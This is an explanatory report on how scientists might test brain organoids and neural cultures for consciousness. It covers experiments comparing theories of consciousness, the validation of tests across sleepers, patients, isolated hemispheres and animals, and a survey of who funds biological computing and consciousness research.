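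*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion project that will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from single neurons in these animals and switch off parts of the brain, which would show whether an area is necessary and not merely active. However, the animals can't give verbal reports.

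Other collaborations test IIT against predictive processing, which explains perception as prediction. Everyone has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but nobody sees a hole there. The two theories have different implications for whether space looks distorted around the blind spot, and *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart et al., 2026) describes a plan to measure this. This kind of test is promising because it concerns what an experience is like and people can answer by comparing distances.

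*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes another planned experiment, using a visual illusion in which a stationary spot vanishes against a moving pattern. Active inference is an account of perception and action based on Friston's free energy principle, which also inspired DishBrain. The researchers predict that people will notice a change in the spot sooner if they move their eyes to look at it than if the same image reaches a still eye. A positive result would give some reason to treat closed-loop cultures differently from open-loop ones. It would not show that a loop is sufficient or necessary for experience, because people who keep their eyes still are conscious too.

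### Using organoids to test the theories

The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on science and philosophy, is supporting a project that reverses the usual order. Instead of using a theory to judge an organoid, the researchers would use organoids to judge theories. They want to study the change between sleep and waking, whose mechanisms they cannot examine directly in people and which works differently in animals. The project has three parts:

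1. The researchers will put cortical organoids into stable sleep-like and wake-like states and find the electrical and metabolic signs that distinguish them.
2. They will do the same with organoids that contain several forebrain regions relevant to arousal, trigger transitions between the states, and follow how activity spreads. They want to know whether it ignites abruptly, as they expect under GNWT, or becomes integrated more gradually, as they expect under IIT, or does some of both.
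3. They will stimulate chosen places to test whether the influence of one area on another, and the changes in connections that underlie learning, depend on the sleep-wake cycle.

It isn't clear that a sudden transition would favour GNWT. Ignition in that theory happens to a particular piece of information, such as a word on a screen, in a brain that is already awake, so it is a different event from waking up. IIT also allows sudden changes. Its supporters think that if the connections between two halves of a brain gradually weakened, one consciousness would at some point split into two. As with the sequence tests, an abrupt burst in a culture may have nothing to do with either theory.

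Even if the theories made clearly different predictions, testing them on organoids would still be circular. When a person wakes, researchers can ask what they were experiencing a moment ago, but they call an organoid "wake-like" only because its recordings resemble those of waking tissue. If activity ignited just as the organoid entered that state, a supporter of GNWT could say that it had behaved as a conscious brain should. A supporter of IIT could accept the recording but say that ignition is just what this tissue does, and that its experience, if it has any, depends on its integrated information. To decide between them, researchers would need to know independently whether the organoid had become conscious at that moment, and the only tests that might show this rely on the theories in dispute.

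Sleep and waking are an imperfect substitute for that knowledge even in people, because sleepers dream. They are a weaker substitute for tissue in a dish, because hardly anyone would say that the ferret slices with wake-like activity were awake.

The project could still contribute indirectly. If the researchers found that a metabolic change always came before the organoid's wake-like state, others could look for the same change in patients waking from an anaesthetic, whose accounts of what they remember would provide the evidence about experience. The researchers could also learn which circuits ignition requires, for example by adding or removing a region, which would help anyone looking for a workspace in lab-grown tissue.

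An organoid might also challenge a theory even if no one knows whether the organoid is conscious. If a very simple one showed ignition and shared information among its parts, GNWT's supporters would have to accept that it might have experiences or say what else they think consciousness requires. Either answer would make the theory more precise but would not necessarily refute it. Tononi, for example, kept IIT despite Aaronson's counterexample of a grid of logic gates.

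### Whether better experiments would be enough

After the Cogitate results came out, Anil Seth said that "no single experiment would decisively refute either theory" (SciTechDaily, *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*). He thought the theories differed too much in their assumptions and explanatory goals, and that the available methods were too coarse.

Seth is nevertheless fairly optimistic about the longer term. With Axel Cleeremans and Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, he argues that the field has reached an "uneasy stasis" but that there are known ways out of it. They want theories precise enough to test, more adversarial collaborations, and large studies across many laboratories. They also want researchers to intervene in the brain instead of only recording it, study perception in more natural settings, perhaps with virtual reality or wearable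 scanners, and pay closer attention to what experiences are like. All three regard a test for consciousness as a key goal and mention organoids among the systems it should cover.

If only 7% of experiments tested more than one theory, as one review found, researchers have hardly begun to compare them, so the lack of a winner so far is only weak evidence that experiments can't decide. But there are more than 200 proposed explanations, by one inclusive count, and the field will not narrow them to one quickly. Most of the experimental programme also depends on people who can describe their experiences, so even if it succeeded, researchers would still need to show that its results apply to cells in a dish.

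*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the main difficulty lies in the measurements. Several theories share the predictions that Cogitate tested. Some higher-order theories also treat the prefrontal cortex as the source of what we consciously see, so the results from the front of the brain challenge both them and GNWT. Lamme's recurrent processing theory shares IIT's emphasis on the back of the cortex. Recording more activity from the same places cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same activity there.

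The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, offer a more radical diagnosis. Since 1990 researchers have looked for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with particular experiences. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), Fallon and Pitts argue that this work relies on the mistaken common-sense assumption that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

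If they are right, Cogitate's results on duration need a new interpretation. An experimenter who assumes that someone is conscious of a picture for 1.5 seconds will look for brain activity that lasts 1.5 seconds, and may pick out the wrong activity or conclude that a theory has failed when it hasn't. The idea resembles Dehaene's suggestion that people's minds wandered but goes further, because even an attentive person's experience might be uneven.

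The proposal that experience occurs only in occasional moments is hard to check. Asking someone whether they are conscious of a picture directs their attention to it, which may make them conscious of it. Questions asked afterwards depend on memory, which might fill in gaps. Still, the proposal weakens any argument that infers steady experience from steady activity. It also complicates testing a dish of cells, since a short recording could miss the moments when experience occurs.

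### What would count as narrowing the field

A failed prediction counts against a theory only to the extent that the failure would be unlikely if the theory were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory initially gives IIT and GNWT a 50% chance each, and that the second burst has a 90% chance of being missing if IIT is true. If that chance is 5% under GNWT, a missing burst would reduce the laboratory's confidence in GNWT to about 5%. If the chance is instead 50%, because people may well have stopped attending, confidence would fall only to about 36%.

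The most useful follow-up would therefore check that people noticed each picture disappear. Researchers could ask them how long they were aware of it and make its disappearance matter. Dehaene suggests having the object slip behind a screen. If people noticed it vanish and recordings from individual prefrontal neurons still showed no burst, that would be strong evidence against GNWT's account of how experiences are updated. Similarly, it would count against IIT if researchers recorded densely from early visual areas, included lower frequencies, and still found no lasting synchrony.

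Switching off the prefrontal cortex would be a stronger test, because IIT's and GNWT's supporters disagree about the outcome. IIT's supporters predict that a person would still experience faces, perhaps without some abstract aspect of them, while GNWT's supporters think the prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role. But an animal that stopped responding to faces might have stopped seeing them or might just be unable to act on what it saw. If it kept responding, that would be good evidence that the part researchers had switched off isn't necessary, though GNWT's supporters could argue that the parietal cortex forms the rest of the workspace.

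For biological computers, a result that separated local theories from global ones would matter much more than one that favoured GNWT over a higher-order theory. GNWT and higher-order theories both require much more organisation than a present-day culture has. Suppose a laboratory divides its confidence equally between local and global theories, and gives a certain organoid a 5% chance of being conscious under the local theories and 0.01% under the global ones. Its overall estimate is about 2.5%. If experiments on people reduced its confidence in the local theories to 10%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. Choosing between two global theories that gave the same 0.01% would leave the estimate at 2.5%.

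In Cogitate, the back of the cortex carried information about which way a face was turned, while the front apparently did not. If participants consciously saw which way the faces were turned, some of their experience probably did not depend on the front of the brain, as supporters of local theories would expect. If they never noticed, as Dehaene suspects, the finding fits GNWT equally well. Occasionally asking participants which way the last face was turned would help show whether they had noticed.

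## Where a test could be checked before it is used on a dish

Experiments on people may take many years to narrow down the theories of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues propose a way to improve tests in the meantime. Researchers would begin with people who can report what they experience, then move to people who can report it only later or not at all, then to animals, and finally to artificial systems and organoids. At each stage they would keep the tests that still agree with one another.

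One human case is closer to an organoid than the others. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting half of the cortex from the rest of the brain and leaving it alive in the skull. Researchers have recently begun to record its activity.

### How the strategy is supposed to work

Bayne and colleagues describe a test by its target population, its specificity, its sensitivity, and how much trust those last two figures deserve, which they call "rational confidence". For example, a specificity measured in brain-injured adults deserves much less trust when a laboratory applies the test to organoids.

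The easiest way to justify a new test is to show that it is a variant of one doctors already accept. If a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, then a patient who imagines tennis on request probably is too. But this argument works only for the kinds of patient the original test suits. Researchers could instead derive a test from a theory of consciousness, but they disagree about which theory is right.

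Bayne and colleagues therefore prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category such as gold, but not jewellery, whose members share an underlying nature. If consciousness is a natural kind, its signs have a common cause and should tend to appear and disappear together. Researchers can look for that cause and then use it to correct the signs they started with.

Thermometers developed this way. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and came to trust the instruments more than the feeling. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

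For consciousness, the procedure would go as follows.

1. Researchers give several tests to healthy adults and keep the ones that agree with what people report.
2. They give these tests to a neighbouring group, such as sedated adults, along with any new test that makes sense only there.
3. They check which tests still agree. A test that no longer matches the others loses credibility, even for healthy adults.
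4. They carry the revised ratings over to the next group.

Two tests will sometimes disagree about one patient. Suppose a patient imagines tennis when asked, but her brain activity shows no sign that she is following the plot of a film. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she had a 20% chance of being conscious before the tests, that the tennis test has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99%, and that the film test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. Passing the tennis test multiplies her odds of being conscious by 20, and failing the film test multiplies them by about 0.56. If the tests' errors are independent, her chance of being conscious is now about 74%, so the film test probably missed a conscious patient.

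It isn't obvious which groups count as neighbours. A newborn is closer to an adult than an octopus is in ancestry and anatomy, but the octopus may be closer in cognitive ability. An organoid could come near the start of the series because it has human cells, or at the very end because it has no behaviour. Bayne and colleagues place organoids after patients, infants and animals, but they don't require researchers to finish validating a test on people and animals before trying it on an organoid.

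### Sleepers, patients and infants

A test could be checked early on sleep and anaesthesia, because researchers can test one person in several states and ask afterwards what the person remembers. Ketamine is especially useful because at some doses it blocks sensation enough for surgery, yet patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. A measure that tracked only responsiveness would class these patients as unconscious.

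Researchers checking a test on sleepers should compare its results with what people report on waking, rather than with their sleep stage, because many sleepers are dreaming. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that woke people from non-REM sleep, in which between 22% and 50% of the reports were of no experience at all. If a researcher counted every non-REM sleeper as unconscious and only 28% were, a perfect test would seem wrong about the other 72%. A better design compares awakenings with and without a dream from the same sleep stage. Studies of this kind have linked the absence of dreams to strong slow waves and weak fast ones, although some sleepers may have dreamed and forgotten it.

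Trying a test on unresponsive patients can show whether it still works in a damaged brain. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) reports that roughly 15% of patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state can change their brain activity on command, so doctors can't treat the diagnosis as proof of unconsciousness. Combining tests with different weaknesses helps. The test that asks patients to imagine playing tennis requires them to understand speech. The sniff test, which checks whether a patient inhales less when offered a smell, requires a working sense of smell. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) requires neither. If all three tests identified the same patients as conscious, a flaw in one of them would be an unlikely explanation.

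In extreme cases, people with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, come closer to the situation of a dish because they lose all movement and much of their sensation. Doctors can mistake the condition for brain death. The patients' brains look normal on a scan, and some who recover remember having been vividly conscious while paralysed. If a test had classed these patients as unconscious, their reports would show that it was wrong.

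Studies of infants and fetuses can show how a response changes as the brain matures. In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues showed faces very briefly to 80 infants and found a late, all-or-none response like the one that accompanies conscious sight in adults. At five months, the response was weak and began only after about 900 milliseconds, so an experimenter who looked for it at the adult time, about 300 milliseconds, would have missed it. In 2021 Julia Moser and colleagues gave a version of the local-global test to fetuses and found a reliable response to a break in the longer pattern only after 35 weeks of pregnancy.

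We can't tell from either result how often the test is wrong about infants. Nobody remembers being a newborn, so people can't later report whether they were conscious then. Comparing test results with later recovery works for patients but not for infants, because almost every infant becomes a conscious adult whatever its test result.

One test proposed for animals checks whether they can learn about new combinations of stimuli, link stimuli separated in time, and reverse what they have learned when circumstances change. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* points out that studies of monkeys usually use about two heavily trained animals, so their results may partly reflect the training.

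### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

All of these groups still have a body, or had one until recently. Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked in 2020 whether consciousness could exist without any connection to a body. They define an "island of awareness" as a stream of experience that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. Their candidates are organoids, brain hemispheres disconnected by epilepsy surgery, and whole brains kept alive outside the skull. In 2019, a group at Yale restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death. The brains showed no brain-wide electrical activity, but the fluid that kept them alive also suppressed neural activity.

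Whether an isolated half-brain could be conscious depends partly on what the brainstem and thalamus do. If they only keep the cortex running, an experimenter might rouse isolated cortex with electricity or chemicals instead. But if activity below the cortex is itself part of consciousness, no amount of stimulation can make isolated cortex conscious.

A hemispherotomy isolates one half of the brain. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased half of the cortex and the brainstem, thalamus and other half, but leave its blood supply intact. The child recovers and lives with the connected half. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of two boys, aged 4 and 17, about three years after surgery. Blood flow in the isolated half was 37% of the healthy average in the older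 boy and 76% in the younger, but activity there still rose and fell together across the same networks as in a healthy brain.

The team then used software that it had trained on 45 brain-injured adults to distinguish minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. For the older boy, the software gave the connected half a 96% chance of being minimally conscious and the isolated half a 65% chance. But he attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, so the connected half was fully conscious. The software could assign only two labels, and neither was right for him. The 65% is therefore not the chance that his isolated half was conscious, and Blauwblomme and colleagues call the result merely indicative.

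In the younger boy, the scans also seemed to show a link between the cerebellum and the isolated cortex, even though the surgeons had cut that connection. The apparent link disappeared when the team removed the signal from a large vein. Researchers rarely know for certain that a connection is missing, as they did here.

A group in Bonn has since scanned 26 people, some of them 19 years after surgery. *Intact functional brain networks in the isolated hemisphere of people after hemispherotomy* reports that all seven of the brain's large networks survived in the isolated half, though they were less distinct from one another than in healthy brains. One is the default-mode network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, describe it as necessary but not sufficient for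 consciousness. Because these networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, finding them is weak evidence of experience.

### Recordings from ten children

Colombo and colleagues instead measured electrical activity, using EEG recordings of ten children aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side of the brain in the other three. All the children were awake during the recordings, which were made up to a year before surgery and, on average, 20 months after it.

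The main measure was the spectral exponent, which shows how quickly the power of the signal falls as frequency rises. Roughly,

*P*(*f*) ≈ *A* × *f*^β

where *P* is the power at frequency *f*, *A* is a constant and β is the exponent. If β is −2, the signal at 10 cycles a second has a hundredth of the power that it has at 1 cycle a second. If β is −3, it has a thousandth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep. Since the exponent depends on proportions, it is less affected than total power by how much cortex a child has lost.

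The researchers compared the children with 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime recording.

| Cortex | Closest match among the healthy children |
|---|---|
| Connected half, before and after surgery | Awake |
| Diseased cortex, before surgery | The lightest stage of sleep |
| The same cortex, after surgery | Between the second and the third, deepest stage of non-REM sleep |

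The exponent of the isolated cortex fell in all ten children. Activity in the connected half did not slow significantly, although that half had also lost its links with the other side. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* found that cutting only the links between the halves in adults does not let one half sleep while the other stays awake. The most likely cause of the slow waves is therefore the loss of input from below the cortex.

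Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that consciousness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. Massimini, the senior author, told Scientific American (*Can a severed brain remain conscious?*) that slow waves are a proxy for unconsciousness, but one that's "not watertight". People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have slow waves while awake. The isolated cortex also differed from a cortex in ordinary sleep. Its waves were smaller and longer, and it had no spindles, the short bursts that the thalamus generates during sleep.

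The conclusion is reasonable, but researchers validated the exponent in brains that still had a thalamus. The team suggests a different kind of test, applying a magnetic pulse and measuring the response, as in PCI, although stimulating an epileptic brain carries a risk. In some patients the isolated cortex still receives signals from the nose, so researchers could also check whether it distinguishes familiar smells from unfamiliar ones. If those tests also suggested deep sleep, the case for unconsciousness would be much stronger, since they don't depend on the shape of the resting EEG.

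No result could be checked against a known answer, because nobody can ask the isolated half what it experienced. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a published reply by Cecconi, Laureys and Annen to the 2020 paper, questioned whether complexity measures would detect subjective experience in such tissue at all. But each patient provides an unusually good comparison, because the two halves have the same genes and age, are recorded in the same session, and one of them is certainly conscious.

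The recordings give some reassurance about organoids. If cortex that grew up in a child's head falls into something like deep sleep when it loses its input, tissue that never had such input seems even less likely to be awake. Size is also reassuring, because most organoids are smaller than the pieces of cortex isolated in experiments on animals, and the smaller pieces were less active. Pieces measuring 10 by 6 millimetres were active only once every 10 to 33 seconds, while pieces measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced a steady slow rhythm.

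But surgery removes an input that the cortex had come to rely on, whereas an organoid develops without it and may adjust. The San Diego organoids had no thalamus, and their waves still became less regular over ten months. A laboratory could also supply chemicals like those present in a waking brain, as researchers did for the ferret slices.

### What an anaesthetic should do to a measure

Researchers can also check a test on brain slices and organoids. An experimenter could add propofol at the concentration that makes people unconscious, then wash it out. If the test measures the network activity that supports consciousness in people, its score should fall and then recover. Experiments on ferret slices have done the reverse, raising PCI with chemicals that produce wake-like activity.

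Anaesthetics make neurons fire less, so a fall in the score might show only that the tissue had gone quiet. To rule this out, the experimenter could use another drug that reduces firing by the same amount and see whether the score falls as far. Ketamine would be a harder test. PCI can detect the vivid experiences people have under ketamine, so if the difference between ketamine and propofol arises in the cortex itself, the score from an adapted version should fall less under ketamine than under a dose of propofol that quietens the tissue equally.

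An organoid may not be mature enough for this comparison. Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits mature neurons but can excite immature ones. A measure that works in adult tissue could therefore not fall in a young organoid. Brain slices from adult animals would be a better place to start.

Anaesthetics can expose a bad measure, but passing this test would not show that a measure detects experience. Hardly anyone thinks a slice of ferret cortex is conscious, even without an anaesthetic, so if an anaesthetic lowers its score, the score can change when experience does not. The measure would then be tracking something that accompanies consciousness in a whole brain and may also occur without it.

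### Whether the chain would hold

Each stage of the strategy relies on the results of the one before, so doubts accumulate. If researchers were 90% sure that a test carried over at each of four steps and 50% sure about a fifth step to organoids, their confidence in the whole chain would be 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 33%. Later stages can correct earlier ones when the tests start to disagree, as Bayne and colleagues can reply, but no stage will reveal an error that all the tests share.

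Researchers calibrate the tests on awake adults, who are both alert and having experiences, so a set of tests could agree perfectly while measuring only alertness. Researchers can guard against this error by using people who have experiences without being alert, such as dreamers.

The assumption that consciousness is one natural kind may also be false. The word "jade" covers two different minerals that look alike, and "consciousness" might cover different things in a person and an organoid. Bayne and colleagues accept that their strategy favours human-like experience and could miss other forms. They reply that there is no evidence yet of more than one kind, and that measures of complexity have agreed well across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. But that agreement comes from human brains, so it is weak evidence about whether tissue outside a brain could be conscious in some other way.

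The last step, to an organoid, is the hardest to justify because an organoid has never received sights or sounds, whereas even the isolated half of a child's brain once did. If consciousness requires a history of interaction with the world, success at every earlier stage would not show that a test works on an organoid.

Researchers might narrow this gap by transplanting organoid tissue into an animal. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues transplanted human cortical organoids into newborn rats, and some of the human neurons later responded when the rats' whiskers moved. A laboratory could check whether a measure taken from the transplant alone distinguishes an awake rat from an anaesthetised one. Success would show that the measure works on this type of tissue. But the transplant is part of a rat's brain, so any experience involved is presumably the rat's.

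The following results would make the step to a dish more or less reasonable.

| Where researchers look | Would support the step | Would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepers in the same stage of sleep | The score is higher before people report a dream than before they report nothing | The score is the same whatever people report |
| Isolated human cortex | Tests based on different theories agree | The tests contradict one another and nobody can explain why |
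| Adults, infants and animals | One scoring rule, fixed in advance, works for all of them | Each group needs its own cut-off |
| A retina or a slice of cerebellum | The score stays low | The score is as high as in waking cortex |
| Human tissue in a rat | The score distinguishes waking from anaesthesia | The score does not change |

The third row is a problem for existing versions of PCI, because scores from people, slices and cultures aren't comparable. If a future test met every condition in the middle column, a high score in an organoid would be a good reason to take precautions. A low score would be weaker evidence of no experience, since the organoid might have a kind of experience that tests based on people can't detect.

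## Who funds this research now

So far, funders have mostly paid for things other than the checks that could justify using a test for experience on neural tissue in a dish. Public agencies and investors have put at least $62 million into biological computing, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has committed $102 million to standard organoid methods and to organoids for testing drugs and chemicals. No grant of known size appears to be mainly for testing neural tissue for experience.

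### The National Science Foundation's programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds work on organoid intelligence, which means getting lab-grown tissue to learn and process information. It hopes this work will lead to computers that adapt better and use less energy than silicon ones. NSF's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI-2024/25)* announced a budget of $30 million for about 15 awards over two years, each worth up to $2 million and lasting four years.

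The first round, in 2024, gave seven teams $2 million each. At least six more awards followed in 2025, worth about $11.9 million together. About $6 million of the combined total is for three projects that use cells other than neurons. One first-round team computes with heart muscle cells and another with liver organoids, while a second-round award listed in NSF's *EFRI BEGIN OI* is for bacteria.

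Every team must study the ethical, legal and social implications of its own project. Ethics scholars must be active members of the team and help shape the research, and the proposal must justify the choice of cells. NSF will not fund work with human embryonic stem cells or human-animal chimeras. But teams choose their own ethical questions, so none has to check whether its tissue has experiences.

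Some teams are studying people's attitudes. Boise State University's *Researchers awarded $2 million grant to advance organoid intelligence research* (2025) describes plans to ask lawyers, politicians, faith leaders and social media influencers about their hopes and fears for the technology. Don Winiecki, who leads the ethics work there, has already said that the team's organoid "can't think". The University of Illinois team will examine public understanding of its research to foster trust, according to NSF, but a project can increase trust without finding out whether the technology deserves it.

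Two awards come closer to testing for experience. UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* describes one of them, a $1.9 million project to test whether organoids can learn from feedback in real time. The team will develop benchmarks for organoid intelligence and use them partly to monitor the tissue for signs of consciousness. It also plans an organoid version of the Turing test, which originally measured whether a person could tell a computer's answers from a human's. Such benchmarks measure problem-solving, so neither a high nor a low score would be strong evidence about experience.

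The other award went to Johns Hopkins University. HigherGov's *EFRI Begin OI*, a copy of the public record, lists the amount as $1,999,508. Bioethicists on the team will define "measurable capacities", including sentience, and set tiered safeguards that apply if evidence of consciousness appears. Among the NSF awards, this work comes closest to a test of experience.

It is also the project where such a test would matter most. The team plans to join cortical tissue to dopamine-producing tissue and to tissue like the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. It will then use reward signals to train the resulting assembloid to play simple video games and guide small robots. If this works, the assembloid will have dopamine and learn from reward, two of the three signs of valence that Browning and Veit listed.

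### Standard organoids and consciousness research

NIH spends more than NSF, but it mainly wants better models of disease and fewer animals in drug testing. Its new Standardized Organoid Modeling Center will develop methods that give the same result in different laboratories. The University of Washington's *NIH establishes nation’s first dedicated organoid development center* (2025) reports that the center's contracts total $87 million for the first three years, or $29 million a year. This is more than four times the yearly cost of the 13 NSF awards. NIH will start with the liver, lung, heart and intestine and add the brain later.

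A second NIH award was intended for work on brain tissue from the start. Johns Hopkins University (2026) will receive $15 million, part of a $150 million programme of technology centres, to build a platform that uses brain organoids to study diseases such as Alzheimer's and to screen for harmful chemicals. According to a copy of the project's NIH abstract, the team includes experts in neuroethics and aims to find reliable signs of learning and memory at the cellular level.

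Both awards could make experience easier to study, though neither is for detecting it. Nobody can estimate how often a test is wrong about a type of organoid if every batch is different. With standard tissue, two laboratories could run the same test and know that a disagreement came from the test.

Most of the consciousness research in this count depends on two charities that the investor John Templeton founded. One of them, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, paid for Cogitate, which tested global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) against integrated information theory (IIT). Press reports when Cogitate launched in 2019 put its cost at about $5 million. The foundation's *Testing Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* lists another $3,499,941 for the companion project in monkeys and mice. The foundation also gave $230,000 for a pilot of that project.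 Its *Identifying the neural mechanisms of loss of consciousness during sleep* lists the same amount for recordings inside sleeping people's brains.

Templeton World Charity Foundation has also funded work on the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Its *Perturbing the brain to measure distinct conscious states* describes a project under Irene Rembado and Christof Koch at the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle. Research like this could improve a test that others later adapt to organoids.

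The other charity, the John Templeton Foundation, funds the project that will compare sleep-like and wake-like states in organoids. The project's grant is the only one in this count whose main subject is conscious states in lab-grown human tissue, but its purpose is to compare theories rather than to find out whether the tissue has experiences.

### What investors are buying

Private investors have put more into biological computing than NSF has. The largest known sum is $25 million, which The Biological Computing Co. (2026) raised in a round led by the venture firm Primary. The San Francisco company feeds images and video into living neurons and uses their activity to improve AI models.

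Cortical Labs had raised $11 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Data center usa neuroni umani per l'AI*. Its backers include Horizons Ventures, Blackbird Ventures and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA created to support technology useful to American intelligence. Gobi Partners (2026) announced a further investment in March of that year, through a fund backed by Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund. Cortical Labs was setting up an engineering and manufacturing centre in Malaysia at the time. Preqin's *Cortical Labs* lists the size of that round as undisclosed, so the $11 million probably excludes it.

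Cortical Labs also received A$245,000 from the Australian government to turn its prototype into a product, as DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026) reports. A much smaller firm, Intactis Bio Corp, raised $250,000 in March 2026 after its neurons "performed" arithmetic and transmitted the words "Hello, World!".

Income from customers is still modest. The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore’s newest data centre needs to be fed* reports that Cortical Labs' Melbourne site has 120 units and around 20 paying customers, who pay $2,200 a month for each unit. The site would earn about $528,000 a year if every customer rented one unit, and about $3.2 million even if all 120 were rented. The company also sells machines, but for now it probably needs to please its next investors at least as much as its customers.

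### The money in one table

| What it buys | Funder | Amount | Period | Recipient and stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building systems | NSF, first round | $14m | Four years from 2024 | Seven teams, to compute with living tissue |
| Building systems | NSF, second round | $11.9m | Four years from 2025 | Six known teams, for the same purpose |
| Building systems | Primary and others | $25m | February 2026 | The Biological Computing Co., to improve AI with neurons |
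| Building systems | Several investors | $11m | Total since 2019 | Cortical Labs, to develop and sell biological computers |
| Building systems | Nucleus Fund | $250,000 | March 2026 | Intactis Bio, to develop its platform |
| Building systems | Australian government | A$245,000 | Reported in April 2026 | Cortical Labs, to bring the CL1 to market |
| Standardising organoids | NIH | $87m | Three years from 2025 | Frederick National Laboratory, for reproducible methods |
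| Standardising organoids | NIH | $15m | Part of a five-year programme | Johns Hopkins, for drug and chemical testing |
| Consciousness science in people | Templeton World Charity Foundation | About $5m | From 2019 | Cogitate, to compare GNWT and IIT |
| Consciousness science in people | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $230,000 | 2023–2025 | University of Wisconsin, to study loss of consciousness in sleep |
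| Consciousness science in animals | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $3.5m | 2021–2026 | University of Wisconsin, to compare GNWT and IIT |
| Consciousness science in animals | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $230,000 | Unknown | Allen Institute, for a pilot of the same project |
| Ethics and public engagement | NSF | Included in its awards | Four years | All 13 teams, to study the implications of their work |
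| Tests of experience in neural tissue | NSF | Included in two awards | 2025–2029 | Johns Hopkins and UC Santa Cruz, to define and monitor capacities |
| Tests of experience in neural tissue | John Templeton Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | An organoid project on sleep, waking and theories of consciousness |

The totals are about $62 million for building systems, $102 million for standardising organoids and $9 million for consciousness science in people and animals. These sums can be compared only roughly because they cover different periods and a company's investment also pays for factories and sales staff.

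Public records allow only a guess at the size of the last two categories, because NSF does not publish separate amounts for ethics. Each NSF project must include work on theory, hardware and ethics. If Johns Hopkins and Santa Cruz divided their awards equally among the three, they would together spend about $1.3 million on ethics. Some of that would go to other questions, such as whether cell donors gave proper consent. Even if all of it went to tests of experience, it would be about 2% of the total for building systems.

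The count is incomplete, and the largest gap is in Europe and Britain. For example, it omits about €3.5 million from the European Commission for Neu-ChiP, a project led by Aston University in Birmingham from 2021 to compute with human neurons grown on chips. It also omits about A$600,000 that an Australian national security programme gave Monash University in 2023 for similar work with Cortical Labs. Together, these grants would add roughly $4.5 million to the total for building biological computers. *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (Agarwal, 2025) mentions British teams at Bristol and Exeter that use FinalSpark's organoids. The Exeter team hopes to restore memory lost to diseases such as Alzheimer's. The table has no grants for either team and no investment figure for FinalSpark.

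American federal awards are easy to find because the government publishes them individually. There is no such record when a university pays a philosopher's salary or a company assigns an engineer to study the question. Research on consciousness in organoids can also come out of a grant for something else. For example, California's public stem-cell agency lists *Brain organoids, consciousness, ethics and moral status* (2022), which proposes a road map for laboratories to assess how likely their own organoids are to be conscious, among the publications connected with its grants. The lack of a listed award is therefore weak evidence that nobody is doing the work, though it more strongly suggests that no large funder has a programme dedicated to it.

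### Why tests of experience get so little

Organisations that fund research on disease want organoids that malfunction in the same way as a patient's brain. The University of California, for example, gave $1.8 million to a group that uses organoids to study autism, according to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *New UCOP Grant to Explore Autism Spectrum Disorder*. How well the tissue predicts a drug's effect does not depend on whether it feels anything.

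This research could, however, weaken the case for using organoids at all. In Fierce Biotech's *NIH earmarks $87M for new organoid center*, NIH's director lists reduced reliance on animals among the benefits of the new centre. If some organoids can suffer, using them instead of mice might replace one welfare problem with another.

Funders of computing look for performance. NSF requires the teams it funds to set measurable goals, and Cortical Labs' investors mention energy use, robotics and cybersecurity. A test of experience would not make a machine faster or more accurate. Funders of consciousness research care about experience, but they have good reason to start with people, who can report what they experienced.

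Test results could also hurt a company's business, so even a company that is certain its machines feel nothing has a commercial reason not to test them. Suppose Cortical Labs ran the 95% test from the earlier example on its 120 units in Melbourne. Even if none of the cultures had experiences, about six would test positive, and the company would have to explain to customers and journalists why it believed these results were mistakes. If all 120 tested negative, critics could reply that nobody had shown the test to be sensitive in a dish.

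A company that developed a good test would bear the costs alone, but every competitor could use it. Economists expect private firms to underinvest in such goods, which is one reason governments fund basic research.

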